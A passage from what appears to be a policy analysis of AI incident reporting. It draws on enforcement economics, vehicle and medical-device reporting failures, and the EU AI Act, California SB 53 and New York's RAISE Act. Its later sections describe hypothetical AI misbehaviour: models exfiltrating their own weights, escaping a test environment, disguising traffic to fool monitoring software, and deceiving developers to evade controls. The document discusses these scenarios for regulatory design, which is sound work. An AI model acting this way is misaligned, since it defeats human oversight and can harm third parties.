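A developer might also report a small problem to hide a large one, so Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to several kinds of violation. Suppose reporters pay $30 million for a serious violation and $10 million for a minor one, and no firm can pay more than $100 million. The authority should then inspect 30 percent of the firms that report nothing and about 22 percent of those that report a minor violation. A firm that reports a serious violation as a minor one pays $10 million at once and has a 22 percent chance of paying another $90 million. Its average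 payment is about $30 million, the same as if it had reported the serious violation. If the authority never inspected firms that reported a violation, the firm would pay only $10 million.

The chance of discovery varies by violation, and the developer knows it better than the regulator does. Suppose half of all violations have a 50 percent chance of being discovered and the other half only 2 percent. With a full penalty of $100 million, the expected penalty is $50 million for the first group and $2 million for the second, an average of $26 million. If the regulator sets the fine for self-reported violations at that average, developers will report only the first group. To get the second group reported too, it would have to set the fine below $2 million, and developers who had expected to pay $50 million would also get that lower fine.

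Kaplow and Shavell recognize that some violators stay silent because they know detection is unlikely, while others underestimate the risk or do not realize they have broken a rule. They also observe that, in practice, reporting often reduces the penalty only modestly, even where a silent violator has a good chance of escaping punishment.

### What an inspection has to find

The assumption that an inspection always reveals a violation is a poor fit for AI developers, since inspectors work largely from the developer's own records. Let *g* be what a developer gains from a violation, such as the money it saves by skipping a safety test, and let *d* be the chance that an inspection finds the violation. If the regulator inspects with probability *q*, the developer expects to pay q × d × F. To deter the violation, this has to be at least as large as the gain, so

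q ≥ g ÷ (d × F)

Suppose the developer gains $30 million from a violation and the penalty is $100 million. If inspections always find the violation, the regulator has to inspect 30 percent of the time to deter it. If they find it half the time, the regulator has to inspect 60 percent of the time. If they find it only a quarter of the time, the required rate is 120 percent, so no amount of inspection is enough. Even with every developer inspected, the penalty would have to rise to at least $120 million.

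False alarms raise the required inspection rate because they reduce the advantage of obeying the law. Kaplow and Shavell show that the authority has to subtract the chance of wrongly convicting an innocent firm from the chance of catching a guilty one. If inspections catch half of the guilty firms they examine but also condemn 10 percent of the innocent ones, the required rate in this example rises from 60 to 75 percent.

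Unlike a tax authority, which cannot audit everyone, a regulator could inspect every frontier developer each year because there are so few, and Illinois will require yearly audits. Making the inspections good enough is harder. Even if the regulator inspects every developer, each inspection needs at least a 30 percent chance of finding the $30 million violation.

Because the developer controls the records, it can lower the chance that a violation is detected, for instance by keeping few logs or storing them in a form that takes an outsider months to understand. Record-keeping requirements, such as the EU's duty to document adversarial testing, raise that chance again.

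Weak inspections also discourage reporting, because they lower the chance of discovery. If the regulator inspects 30 percent of developers and finds half of the violations at those it inspects, a violator that stays silent has only a 15 percent chance of being caught. With a penalty of $100 million, it will report only if the total cost of reporting is less than $15 million. But at that cost, a developer that gains $30 million from a violation and then reports it still keeps more than $15 million.

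### Why silence does not always reveal bad news

In some markets, sellers disclose bad news without the threat of inspection, because buyers assume the worst about a seller that says nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller need not say how many apples are in a box, but anything it says must be true. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers can infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they can infer that the box is empty. Every seller with at least one apple therefore does best to state the exact number.

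Economists call this process "unraveling". The best of the silent sellers always gains by disclosing its quality, then the best of those still silent does the same, and so on. The theory suggests that if one AI developer publishes its biology test results and another does not, the regulator should assume that the second developer's results are as bad as they could be.

The argument depends on conditions that AI developers often do not meet. Buyers must be able to check the seller's statements easily. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. A developer's claim to have carried out "appropriate testing" is more like the doctor's claim.

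Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold news whose release would not hurt the business. One explanation is that outsiders cannot be sure the managers have any news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) describes how sellers whose information is bad enough can hide among those that have none.

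Suppose the biology test gives each model a danger score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and only half of all developers have run it. Outsiders judge every silent developer by the average score of the silent group, so a developer that knows its score will publish only if it is below that average. The average works out to about 59, so developers that score higher can hide among those that haven't run the test.

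To check this, imagine 1,000 developers. The 500 that never ran the test would score 50 on average. Of the 500 that did, about 207 scored above 59 and stay silent, and these average about 79. The silent developers therefore average about 59, which matches the cut-off. Only 29 percent of them are hiding a bad result, so a regulator that assumed they all were would be wrong about most of them. A regulator that instead judged each by the group's average would treat a developer that scored 95 as if it had scored 59.

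If *k* is the share of developers that have run the test, the cut-off *t*, as a fraction of the maximum score, is

t = (1 − √(1 − k)) ÷ k

When 90 percent of developers have run the test, the cut-off rises to 76, and 68 percent of those who stay silent are withholding a score. When all of them have run it, the cut-off reaches 100 and no developer can hide a bad score by staying silent, which is Grossman's result. A regulator can therefore learn more from silence if it first establishes who has run the test, even before it sees any scores.

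### When penalties reward ignorance

A duty to disclose known risks can reduce the number of risks that companies know about. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compare firms that must disclose what they learn with firms that may withhold it. Information is worth less to a firm that must publish it even when it is bad, so firms under a disclosure duty acquire less of it.

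Suppose a safety test costs $2 million. It has an 80 percent chance of a good result, which would bring in $5 million in extra sales, and a 20 percent chance of a bad one, which would cost $40 million in delays and lost sales if it became known. A developer that can hide a bad result at no cost expects to gain $2 million from the test, so it runs it, but if it had to disclose any result, it would expect to lose $6 million and would not run the test.

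In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) find that a seller will fail to test its product and disclose the result only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding something, so the seller has to test and publish the result to reassure them. A duty to disclose weakens this pressure because silence then suggests that the seller has no result to disclose, and not having tested becomes an acceptable reason for silence.

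Polinsky and Shavell's model is a weak argument for leaving disclosure to AI developers. In the model, the advantage of voluntary disclosure is that firms test more, so consumers hear more good news. A regulator of severe risks mainly needs the bad news, and the victims of an AI-enabled attack may not be customers who chose the product. A developer that privately discovers a danger can also fix it, which is a benefit of voluntary testing that the model omits, but the public would have to trust the developer to do so. Less testing may also not always be a loss. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers.

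In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) model an agency that looks for concealed information and fines the firms that hide it. In their model, stricter enforcement makes firms report less selectively but also search for less information. They conclude that it may be best to enforce the duty to disclose imperfectly and let some information stay hidden.

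Heavier penalties may even reduce disclosure by firms that already have the information. Dye (2017) models the sale of an asset by a seller who owes the buyers damages if they later discover that he withheld an estimate of its value. The seller discloses *less* often when the damages or the chance of being caught increase, probably because buyers who expect compensation for concealment pay more when the seller is silent. Similarly, *No news is good news* (2016) describes how the risk of litigation makes investors read silence as a good sign. However, *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) describes conditions under which greater liability encourages disclosure. These are models of investors and prices, and Dye's result may not apply to AI regulation because the fines go to the state instead of compensating buyers. The finding about silence seems more relevant,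 since the public may be reassured by a developer's silence precisely because the law requires it to report.

The most direct remedy is to penalize developers for not testing. In the $2 million example, the developer will run the test if it expects to pay more than $6 million for skipping it. A $1 million fine is again too small, but a regulator can notice a missing test more easily than a hidden result. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a disclosure duty would be clearly desirable if the government could perfectly control what firms investigate.

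In reality, regulators know too little to do this well. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American rules required manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Manufacturers also had to test how mattresses withstood a flame, but not whether the smoke was toxic. A duty to test an AI model for known dangers, or to monitor it for incidents as OpenAI has proposed, would leave similar gaps wherever the legislature failed to foresee a problem.

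### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for problems they report under certain conditions. The best-known example is in American aviation. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can report it within ten days to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA removes the pilot's name before it shares the report, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, even if it learns of the violation in another way. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

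The objection that safe harbours excuse misconduct is correct for deliberate violations. A developer that saves $30 million by skipping a test, confesses, and pays no penalty has profited from breaking the law. Suppose that reporting costs it $5 million before any penalty, and that silence would cost $40 million on average. The penalty for a developer that reports must then be at least $25 million, or the violation is still profitable, and at most $35 million, or the developer will stay silent. Complete immunity deters the violation only if the developer gains no more from it than the $5 million it spends on reporting.

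The objection to immunity is much weaker for honest mistakes. A pilot gains nothing from misreading an altitude, so forgiving the mistake gives nobody a reason to repeat it. The same is true of a developer whose model escapes through a flaw its staff looked for and missed. The case for forgiveness is less clear when the developer saved money by not looking. A safe harbour for AI incidents could therefore forgive the incident but leave the developer liable for any safety duty it knowingly neglected. Developers would then be more cautious about reporting incidents that expose such neglect, and the regulator would lose some of the reports it most wants. I do not see how immunity alone could avoid this trade-off.

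 Better inspections ease it, because a developer that expects the neglect to come out anyway has less to lose by reporting.

Immunity may also be a weaker incentive to report for a company than for a pilot. A pilot's report takes little time, and the main fear is losing a licence, so a promise not to punish removes most of the reason to stay silent. In the California example, the developer already faced no penalty for reporting, but it stayed silent because of the $5 million in other costs. To change that, a safe harbour would have to reduce those costs, for example by keeping reports confidential or barring their use in lawsuits. Either measure might make it harder for victims to learn what happened or to win compensation.

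The effect of a safe harbour also depends on whom it protects. Pilots report for themselves, but a developer can report only what its employees tell it, and an engineer who caused an incident may fear dismissal or prosecution more than the company fears a fine. Angelucci and Han, in their work on corporate crime, note that schemes for companies often shield the employees involved as well, while schemes for employees are rare and don't systematically address the company's penalty.

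The earlier a company reports, the larger its discount should be. Kaplow and Shavell argue that someone who confesses should receive a larger reduction when the police have little evidence than when they have a lot. If the full penalty is $100 million, a developer that reports when it has a 10 percent chance of being discovered should pay no more than $10 million, less its reporting costs. Once a journalist has the story and the chance is 80 percent, the developer would be willing to pay nearly $80 million. A discount that shrinks over time gives the developer a reason to report early, when the regulator can still use the information to prevent harm.

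## What have early-warning reports caught and missed in other industries?

An early report prevents harm only if someone at the regulator reads and understands it. Since 2003, American carmakers have had to file early-warning reports before anyone has established a violation and, ideally, before serious harm has occurred. Makers of medical devices and operators of automated vehicles report under similar rules. Auditors have examined the car and device systems closely, so there is good evidence of where the information gets lost.

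### How vehicle reporting works

In August 2000 Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres whose treads could peel off at speed. Many were on Ford Explorers, which sometimes rolled over when a tyre failed. Firestone had already received injury and damage claims about the tyres, and Ford had been replacing them in Saudi Arabia and other countries since 1999. American law did not require either company to report the claims or the replacements to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Within three months Congress passed the TREAD Act, which let NHTSA demand such information routinely.

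NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* sets out the current duties. A company that makes at least 5,000 light vehicles a year must report each quarter how many warranty claims, consumer complaints, property-damage claims and field reports it received. A field report is a message to the manufacturer about a fault, for example from a repair shop or an employee. The company must also list each claim of death or injury and send copies of the field reports that did not come from dealers. It must report a foreign recall within five days, which closes the gap that Ford's overseas replacements exposed.

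The quarterly reports are slow. Counts for January to March 2026 were due on 3 June, so NHTSA might not learn of a claim that a company received on 1 January until five months later.

The manufacturer labels each item with a code for the part or condition involved, such as steering, air bags or fire. There are 24 codes for vehicles, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's audit of the system, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), found that NHTSA gave manufacturers no detailed guidance on choosing a code. A company could choose the code for air bags, seats or electrical systems when reporting a fault in an air-bag part inside a seat.

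At the time of the audit, four employees screened these data. They ran statistical tests on the counts to find vehicles that stood out and used a text filter to choose which field reports to read. A separate group handled complaints that drivers sent to NHTSA directly. One employee read every complaint, about 330 a day in 2014, spending a few seconds on each, and forwarded about a tenth to eight specialists. A specialist who noticed a pattern could propose an investigation. Division chiefs then accepted the proposal, declined it or sent it to a panel.

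Officials at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decided whether to investigate by considering the rate of complaints, the severity of the problem and whether anyone had identified a faulty part or cause, with no fixed number of reports that triggered an investigation. NHTSA's lawyers said that severity plus either of the other two was enough to force a recall, but the head of the screening division wanted all three before opening an investigation. Screeners therefore tried to find the cause of a defect themselves, although that was the purpose of the investigation. In 2013 the agency declined 32 of 56 proposals to investigate light vehicles, and it had no written justification for 18 of the 32.

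A more basic flaw in the statistical tests was that NHTSA had not worked out what results to expect from vehicles without defects. Suppose the agency compares 200 models on 24 codes each, using a test that wrongly flags a sound vehicle 1 percent of the time. Across those 4,800 comparisons, it should expect about 48 false alarms even if no vehicle has a defect. If the test flags 60 cases, most of them are probably due to chance, but the agency can't know that without doing this calculation.

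### The General Motors ignition switch

In some General Motors (GM) cars, a driver's knee could bump the key ring and turn the ignition from "run" to "accessory". This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries, and The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* counts at least 124 deaths.

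In March 2007 an NHTSA analyst used early-warning data to flag a pattern of air bags failing to inflate in the Chevrolet Cobalt. That September a screener proposed an investigation, citing 4 deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. The panel declined the proposal in November, more than six years before the recall.

The agency missed the cause partly because the evidence was scattered across categories. When an employee reported that a knee had stopped the engine, GM filed the account under "engine". Two years later it filed a very similar account under "electrical". It filed a bulletin to repair shops about the same fault under "steering". NHTSA's contractors mislabelled a driver's 2003 complaint as a problem with a headlight switch.

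Consistent codes would have helped but not solved the case. Even with perfect labels, the stalled engines and the failed air bags would have been in separate categories, and to connect them, someone had to know that turning off the ignition also turns off the air bags.

In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about ignition switches turning off. He concluded that the switch had probably kept the air bags from inflating. GM sent his report to NHTSA that year, where two employees reviewed it, but neither recorded the link between the switch and the air bags. NHTSA's own crash investigators reached a similar conclusion that April, but the defects office told the auditors that its staff had not reviewed their report.

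The Inspector General attributes these failures largely to a lack of expertise. The panel misunderstood how air bags work and thought the air bags had not deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. Three screeners assigned to air-bag cases had no training in air bags.

The agency compared the Cobalt with similar cars but drew the wrong conclusion. In 2007, an investigator argued against opening a case because the rate of air-bag complaints was about the same as for similar models. In a 2011 analysis of 22 vehicles with possible air-bag problems, the Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints, but fourth for fatal incidents and second for injuries. Complaints are a poor measure of a defect that can kill the driver, so an agency looking for severe harm should give more weight to death and injury reports.

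Some evidence went unread because the text filter could not open .docx files, the format in which GM began sending most of its documents in 2012. NHTSA received 13 air-bag field reports on Cobalts that may have involved the switch, but its staff read only one before the recall. They did not notice the problem with the files until after the recall.

The audit did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew, so it is harder to say what the company never submitted. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) lists a $35 million penalty against GM for recalling the cars too late, and another of $441,000 for failing to answer a formal demand for information fully by the deadline. But by 2007 NHTSA already had enough information to open an investigation, and it might have failed to use more data from GM, just as it failed to use the trooper's report.

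### Honda's missing reports

Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury between 2003 and 2014. It paid a $35 million penalty for this and another $35 million for not reporting certain warranty claims and customer programmes. Congress had capped the penalty at $35 million for each series of violations, so Honda paid about $20,000 for each unreported death or injury claim.

Honda hired a lawyer to find out why cases were missing from its reports to NHTSA. *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting* (Klein, 2014) traces much of the problem to a computer program that copied cases from the legal department's database into the reports. The law covers written claims but not purely spoken ones, so the program skipped any case with no date in the field for a written claim. Staff often opened a case after a phone call, left that field blank, and did not fill it in when a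 letter arrived. They did not understand that the field determined whether a case was reported to NHTSA.

The program also skipped cases whose internal label did not match one of NHTSA's codes. It included a brake case if an employee chose a detailed label, but skipped it if the employee chose the general heading "brakes".

Honda's interpretation of the law accounted for more of the missing reports than the software did. The rules require a company to report a death or injury when it receives a "notice" alleging that a possible defect was the cause. Honda did not count documents it had obtained itself, such as a police report requested by its own investigator. When Klein's team applied Honda's interpretation to the skipped files, it found 431 reportable cases. A broader reading, with doubtful cases counted as reportable, added 1,298, or three quarters of the missing reports. In NHTSA's *Consent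 Order*, which settled the case, Honda acknowledged that its interpretation had been incorrect.

Klein saw no sign of deliberate concealment. The same gaps affected pressure washers and rototillers, which the law does not cover, and the missing reports were spread across car models roughly in proportion to sales. Although Honda paid for the audit, these patterns are fairly good evidence that the errors began unintentionally, but they do not explain why the errors lasted.

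Honda's *Questions and Answers* (2014) says that an employee noticed a problem with the date field in 2011. Around the end of that year, two NHTSA employees compared Honda's early-warning reports with a list of air-bag injuries and deaths that the company had supplied for a recall. About half a dozen incidents were missing from the reports, and the NHTSA employees phoned Honda to ask why. Honda changed its procedures in early 2012 but never gave NHTSA a full explanation. Klein could not establish why, and suggests that each person may have thought someone else was dealing with it.

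NHTSA did not press Honda for an answer either, and it took no enforcement action until Honda reported the omissions itself in October 2014. By then the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, had accused Honda of failing to report incidents involving its air bags, according to The Truth About Cars' *Honda Admits Underreporting US Death, Injury Claims Since 2003* (2014).

NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it to check early-warning reports. The head of its defects office told the Inspector General that it relied on the "honor system". Its requests for the documents behind the reported figures fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014. One maker of recreational vehicles filed no early-warning data for about ten years. NHTSA knew of the gap from November 2004 but did nothing until 2014.

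Some companies used wording, rather than omission, to keep incidents out of an unwelcome category. NHTSA staff told the auditors that certain manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in field reports to keep an incident from counting as a fire. An agency that only counts codes will miss this, though someone who reads the reports might catch it.

Under the settlement, Honda had to supply the missing reports, write down its procedures, train its staff and pay for two outside audits with public results. NHTSA accepted all 17 of the Inspector General's recommendations, but it had not always acted on advice it accepted. In a follow-up on recommendations from 2011, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the defects office had written a training plan but had not carried it out.

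### Medical devices

Carmakers received the claims that they failed to pass on, but most information about problems with medical devices never reached the manufacturer. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) surveyed a representative sample of American community hospitals about problems with ten kinds of device in 1984, before manufacturers had any duty to report. GAO then traced each report from the hospital to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to wherever it stopped.

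Fewer than 1 percent of the medical device problems in a survey of hospitals reached the FDA's files, according to *Medical Devices* (Chelimsky, 1987), GAO's testimony to Congress on the survey. Hospitals reported 593 of the 1,175 problems to someone outside the hospital, mostly by word of mouth. Many of these reports went to sales representatives or regional offices, and manufacturers had only 12 percent of the incidents in their central files.

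GAO chose devices that experts expected to cause problems, so the 1 percent figure may not hold for all devices. GAO also accepted that the FDA did not need to know about every fault. More worryingly, hospitals were less likely to report a problem that had injured a patient than one that had not, and they did not report the only death in the survey. They reported problems almost twice as often when the device was under a warranty, service contract or exchange agreement. Many hospitals seem to have contacted the manufacturer mainly to get a machine repaired rather than to warn the regulator.

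A rule that took effect in December 1984 required medical device manufacturers to report serious problems to the FDA. Reports rose from about 2,500 a year to about 18,000, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), a review of the rule's first three years. But the review also found that only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year, and that the FDA's system could not handle the reports it received.

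In 1990 Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals. Manufacturers filed almost four times as many reports in the early 1990s as in the late 1980s, but GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) concluded that the FDA still did not act on them systematically and the system was not giving the early warning Congress had intended. Requiring more organizations to report had mostly shifted the bottleneck from hospitals to the FDA.

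The FDA later reduced the reporting load by letting some manufacturers summarise well-known problems in periodic reports, which it left out of its public database. Kaiser Health News revealed the extent of this in 2019. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the summaries contained nearly 10,000. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released records of about 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999. The agency had this information all along, but surgeons choosing a stapler and outside researchers who might have questioned the agency's judgment did not. Vehicle data have a similar gap, since NHTSA's *Compendium for Motor Vehicles having an Annual Production of 500 or more* lists warranty claims, field reports and consumer complaints as confidential.

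Even complete counts would not show which device is more dangerous. Suppose one heart catheter has 50 reports from 1,000 operations and another has 100 from 10,000. The second has twice as many reports but a fifth of the rate. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* points out that the FDA's database does not record how many procedures used each device, so nobody can calculate such rates from it.

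Software can also harm patients without breaking down, which makes the harm harder to report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined FDA reports on AI-based devices that the agency authorised between 2010 and 2023. Much of the data was missing or vague, and the reports did not cover the most significant risks, such as training data that do not represent the patients the device is used on. A doctor who sees one wrong result usually cannot tell that the software is wrong more often for a certain group, so there may be no single event to report.

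### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required companies to report individual crashes that involve automated driving or driver-assistance systems. These reports come in much faster than the quarterly ones. The order's best-known test came on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

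Cruise reported the crash on time, but its reports to NHTSA left out the fact that its driverless taxi had dragged a pedestrian. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The department suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

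Cruise later agreed to pay about $2.1 million in fines, a small sum for a company that had been spending hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. This included $1.5 million to NHTSA, agreed in September 2024, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay the other $500,000. Losing its permits hurt far more, because Cruise could not run its driverless service in California without them.

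A more specific reporting form might have kept Cruise from omitting the dragging. A company that only has to describe the crash can end its account at a convenient point. If the form had asked for everything the vehicle did between first contact and its final position, Cruise would have had to report the dragging or give a false answer. It is also easier to prove that a specific answer is false than that a description is incomplete.

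In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crashes that Tesla had reported several months or more after they happened. NHTSA's order generally required a report within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. That may be true, since faulty software at Honda also hid reports for years. NHTSA can test the explanation by checking when Tesla's servers received data from each car and whether Tesla has reported crashes on time since the fix.

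A revised version of the order took effect in June 2025. It gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and it no longer requires them to report some minor collisions. Fewer trivial reports may help NHTSA's staff concentrate on the serious ones. The order still does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so a company with a large fleet can look more dangerous than a small one that has more crashes per mile.

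### Which features would work for AI?

AI developers must now also report certain incidents, but a regulator of frontier models will see far fewer events than NHTSA or the FDA, and those events will be less alike. These differences change which parts of a reporting system are worth copying.

Fixed fields also work well for the basic facts of an AI incident. Every report can give the model's version, when the incident began, when staff noticed it, which outside systems the model reached, and what it did before someone stopped it. A fixed list of causes is less useful, because a new kind of failure will not fit the list and the developer will put it under whichever cause seems least alarming. It is better for the regulator to ask for the cause in plain text and have someone read it. The regulator should also ask about any empty field, since a blank date at Honda removed the whole case from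 its reports.

To compare incident counts, an AI regulator needs to know how many test runs each developer carried out and what share of them it monitored. Suppose one developer monitors a random tenth of its runs and finds 3 escapes, while another monitors every run and finds 10. If both carried out the same number of runs, the first probably had about 30 escapes, but a regulator that compared only the reported totals would investigate the second.

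Rates are imprecise when events are rare. If a developer monitors 1,000 similar runs and sees no escape, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, because even at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none. The trend tests that NHTSA runs on thousands of warranty claims would therefore find very little in AI reports. In 2012 and 2013, NHTSA's screeners set aside air-bag complaints about a Cobalt and two Ions with the note "no actionable trend indicated". An AI regulator that waits for a trend may not act until there have been several more serious incidents, so one alarming near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) should be enough to start an inquiry.

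In these cases, comparing reports with a second source exposed more than the statistical tests did. The second source can come from the same company. The two NHTSA employees found the gap in Honda's reporting by comparing two documents that Honda had written for different purposes. An AI regulator could similarly compare a developer's incident reports with its published safety reports and research papers, at very little cost. The comparison only helps if someone follows up, which took nearly three years in Honda's case.

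Skilled staff matter most. No one can read 78,000 complaints a year carefully, but serious AI incidents are rare enough that a few specialists could read every report in full and ask for the logs behind it. They would also need to record why they closed a case and who was still monitoring it. When NHTSA's panel declined to investigate the Cobalt in 2007, it asked for someone to keep monitoring the air bags. The screener assigned to do this left the agency in 2008, and nobody took over the task.

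## What must AI developers report, how soon, and what falls outside the duty?

Even a well-staffed regulator can read only the reports that developers send, and developers must report an event only if it meets the legal definition of an incident. The EU AI Act calls this a "serious incident", and California's SB 53 calls it a "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition as California but set shorter reporting deadlines, according to Fischer and Presta.

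| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Any of four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require harm | Essentially as in California |
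| Start of the clock | Code: the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | The developer discovers the incident | The developer learns of the incident |
| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours; in Illinois, 24 hours for an imminent risk |
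| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Cal OES; urgent reports go to a suitable authority, such as the police | New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: the emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Required content | Act: "relevant information". Code: dates, harm, chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response | Date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use | Largely as in California |
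| Follow-up | Code: an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | The developer may file an amended report | Largely as in California |
| In force | Duty since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | New York: from 1 January 2027. Illinois: from 1 January 2027 under the text of the Act, but from 1 January 2028 according to the National Law Review |

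The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a covered model to report "without undue delay", but it sets no number of days. The fixed deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it, but a developer that has not could argue that three weeks is a reasonable time to investigate a complicated attack.

### What counts as an incident

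The EU definition of a serious incident fits AI models badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems. The Act distinguishes a model, which is essentially a set of trained numbers called weights, from a system, which is a model set up for some use, such as a chatbot. The Act originally covered only systems with a specific purpose, as Herbosch and a co-author explain in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. Legislators added the section on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but they did not adapt the definition.

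If a cyberattack doesn't hurt anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, the most relevant part of the definition of a serious incident is usually serious harm to property. Herbosch thinks "property" probably means physical objects. On that reading, a model could steal a company's source code without the theft counting as a serious incident.

The Commission's guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. Examples include cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which someone, or the model itself, copies the weights out of a secure environment. The Code has similar wording. Neither document binds developers or courts, but the Commission is the only enforcer and says it will follow its guidelines, so a developer that ignores them takes a real risk.

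It is less clear whether the guidelines cover attacks *by* a model as well as attacks on one. Herbosch argues that they do, since a model that copies out its own weights is the attacker. That seems right, especially because the Code lists cyberattacks by models among the risks that developers must address. But the guidelines don't explain what makes a breach "serious", and the developer is the first to decide whether a breach qualifies.

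California wrote its definition with models in mind, but set the threshold very high. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
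4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

LawAI slightly overstates the law when it describes the first three as requiring physical harm, because the second can also cover purely financial losses. A catastrophic risk includes the risk of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and AGORA's copy of the statute defines property to include intangible property. A model that stole $2 billion from bank accounts would therefore qualify without injuring anyone. The exception is narrow, since even a $900 million theft would fall below the threshold.

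The high threshold also weakens the 24-hour rule. A developer must give notice within 24 hours when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a model has escaped control and is about to shut down a hospital's power supply, the third category does not yet apply, because the loss of control has not injured anyone. SB 53 would not clearly require urgent notice until someone was injured, unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

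This seems inconsistent with the legislature's reasons for the law. The legislature wrote in its findings that timely reports should inform public authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", but authorities who receive a report after a death learn of a risk that has already emerged.

The fourth category is the only one designed to apply before harm occurs, and it depends on a judgment that nobody knows how to make. Suppose an episode of deception leads a developer's experts to raise their estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to two in a million. The risk has doubled, which sounds material, but it is still tiny. Honest lawyers could disagree about whether the developer should report it. If the developer decides not to, Cal OES never learns that the question came up.

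### Three invented events

Small differences in the facts determine whether a developer has to report. In each of the hypothetical events below, the developer trained the model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Event | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights of a released model, and no injury follows | No report | Report, if the Commission's guidelines are right |
| A model leaves its test environment, and staff stop it before it reaches anyone else's system | Probably no report | Unclear, but probably no report |
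| An unreleased model breaks into another company's servers and causes $20 million in damage | Probably no report | Unclear, because the Act may not cover the model |

**Stolen weights.** The first category of SB 53 covers this theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The second does not cover human thieves copying a file, even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, because a catastrophic risk has to involve the model itself doing something, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or evading control. California would therefore have a right to a report only if someone later used the stolen model to hurt people, when it would be much too late to recover the copies. The EU result is better because the guidelines name this kind of theft as a serious breach and the Code gives the developer five days to report it.

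**A model that escapes and is stopped.** The model exploits a flaw in the software that isolates it to connect to the internet, and staff stop it after ten minutes. Nobody is hurt, so the third category of SB 53 does not apply. The fourth requires deception, and exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily deceptive. If the model had also disguised its traffic to fool the monitoring software, the developer would still have to decide whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer could reasonably conclude that it did not, because staff stopped the model so quickly.

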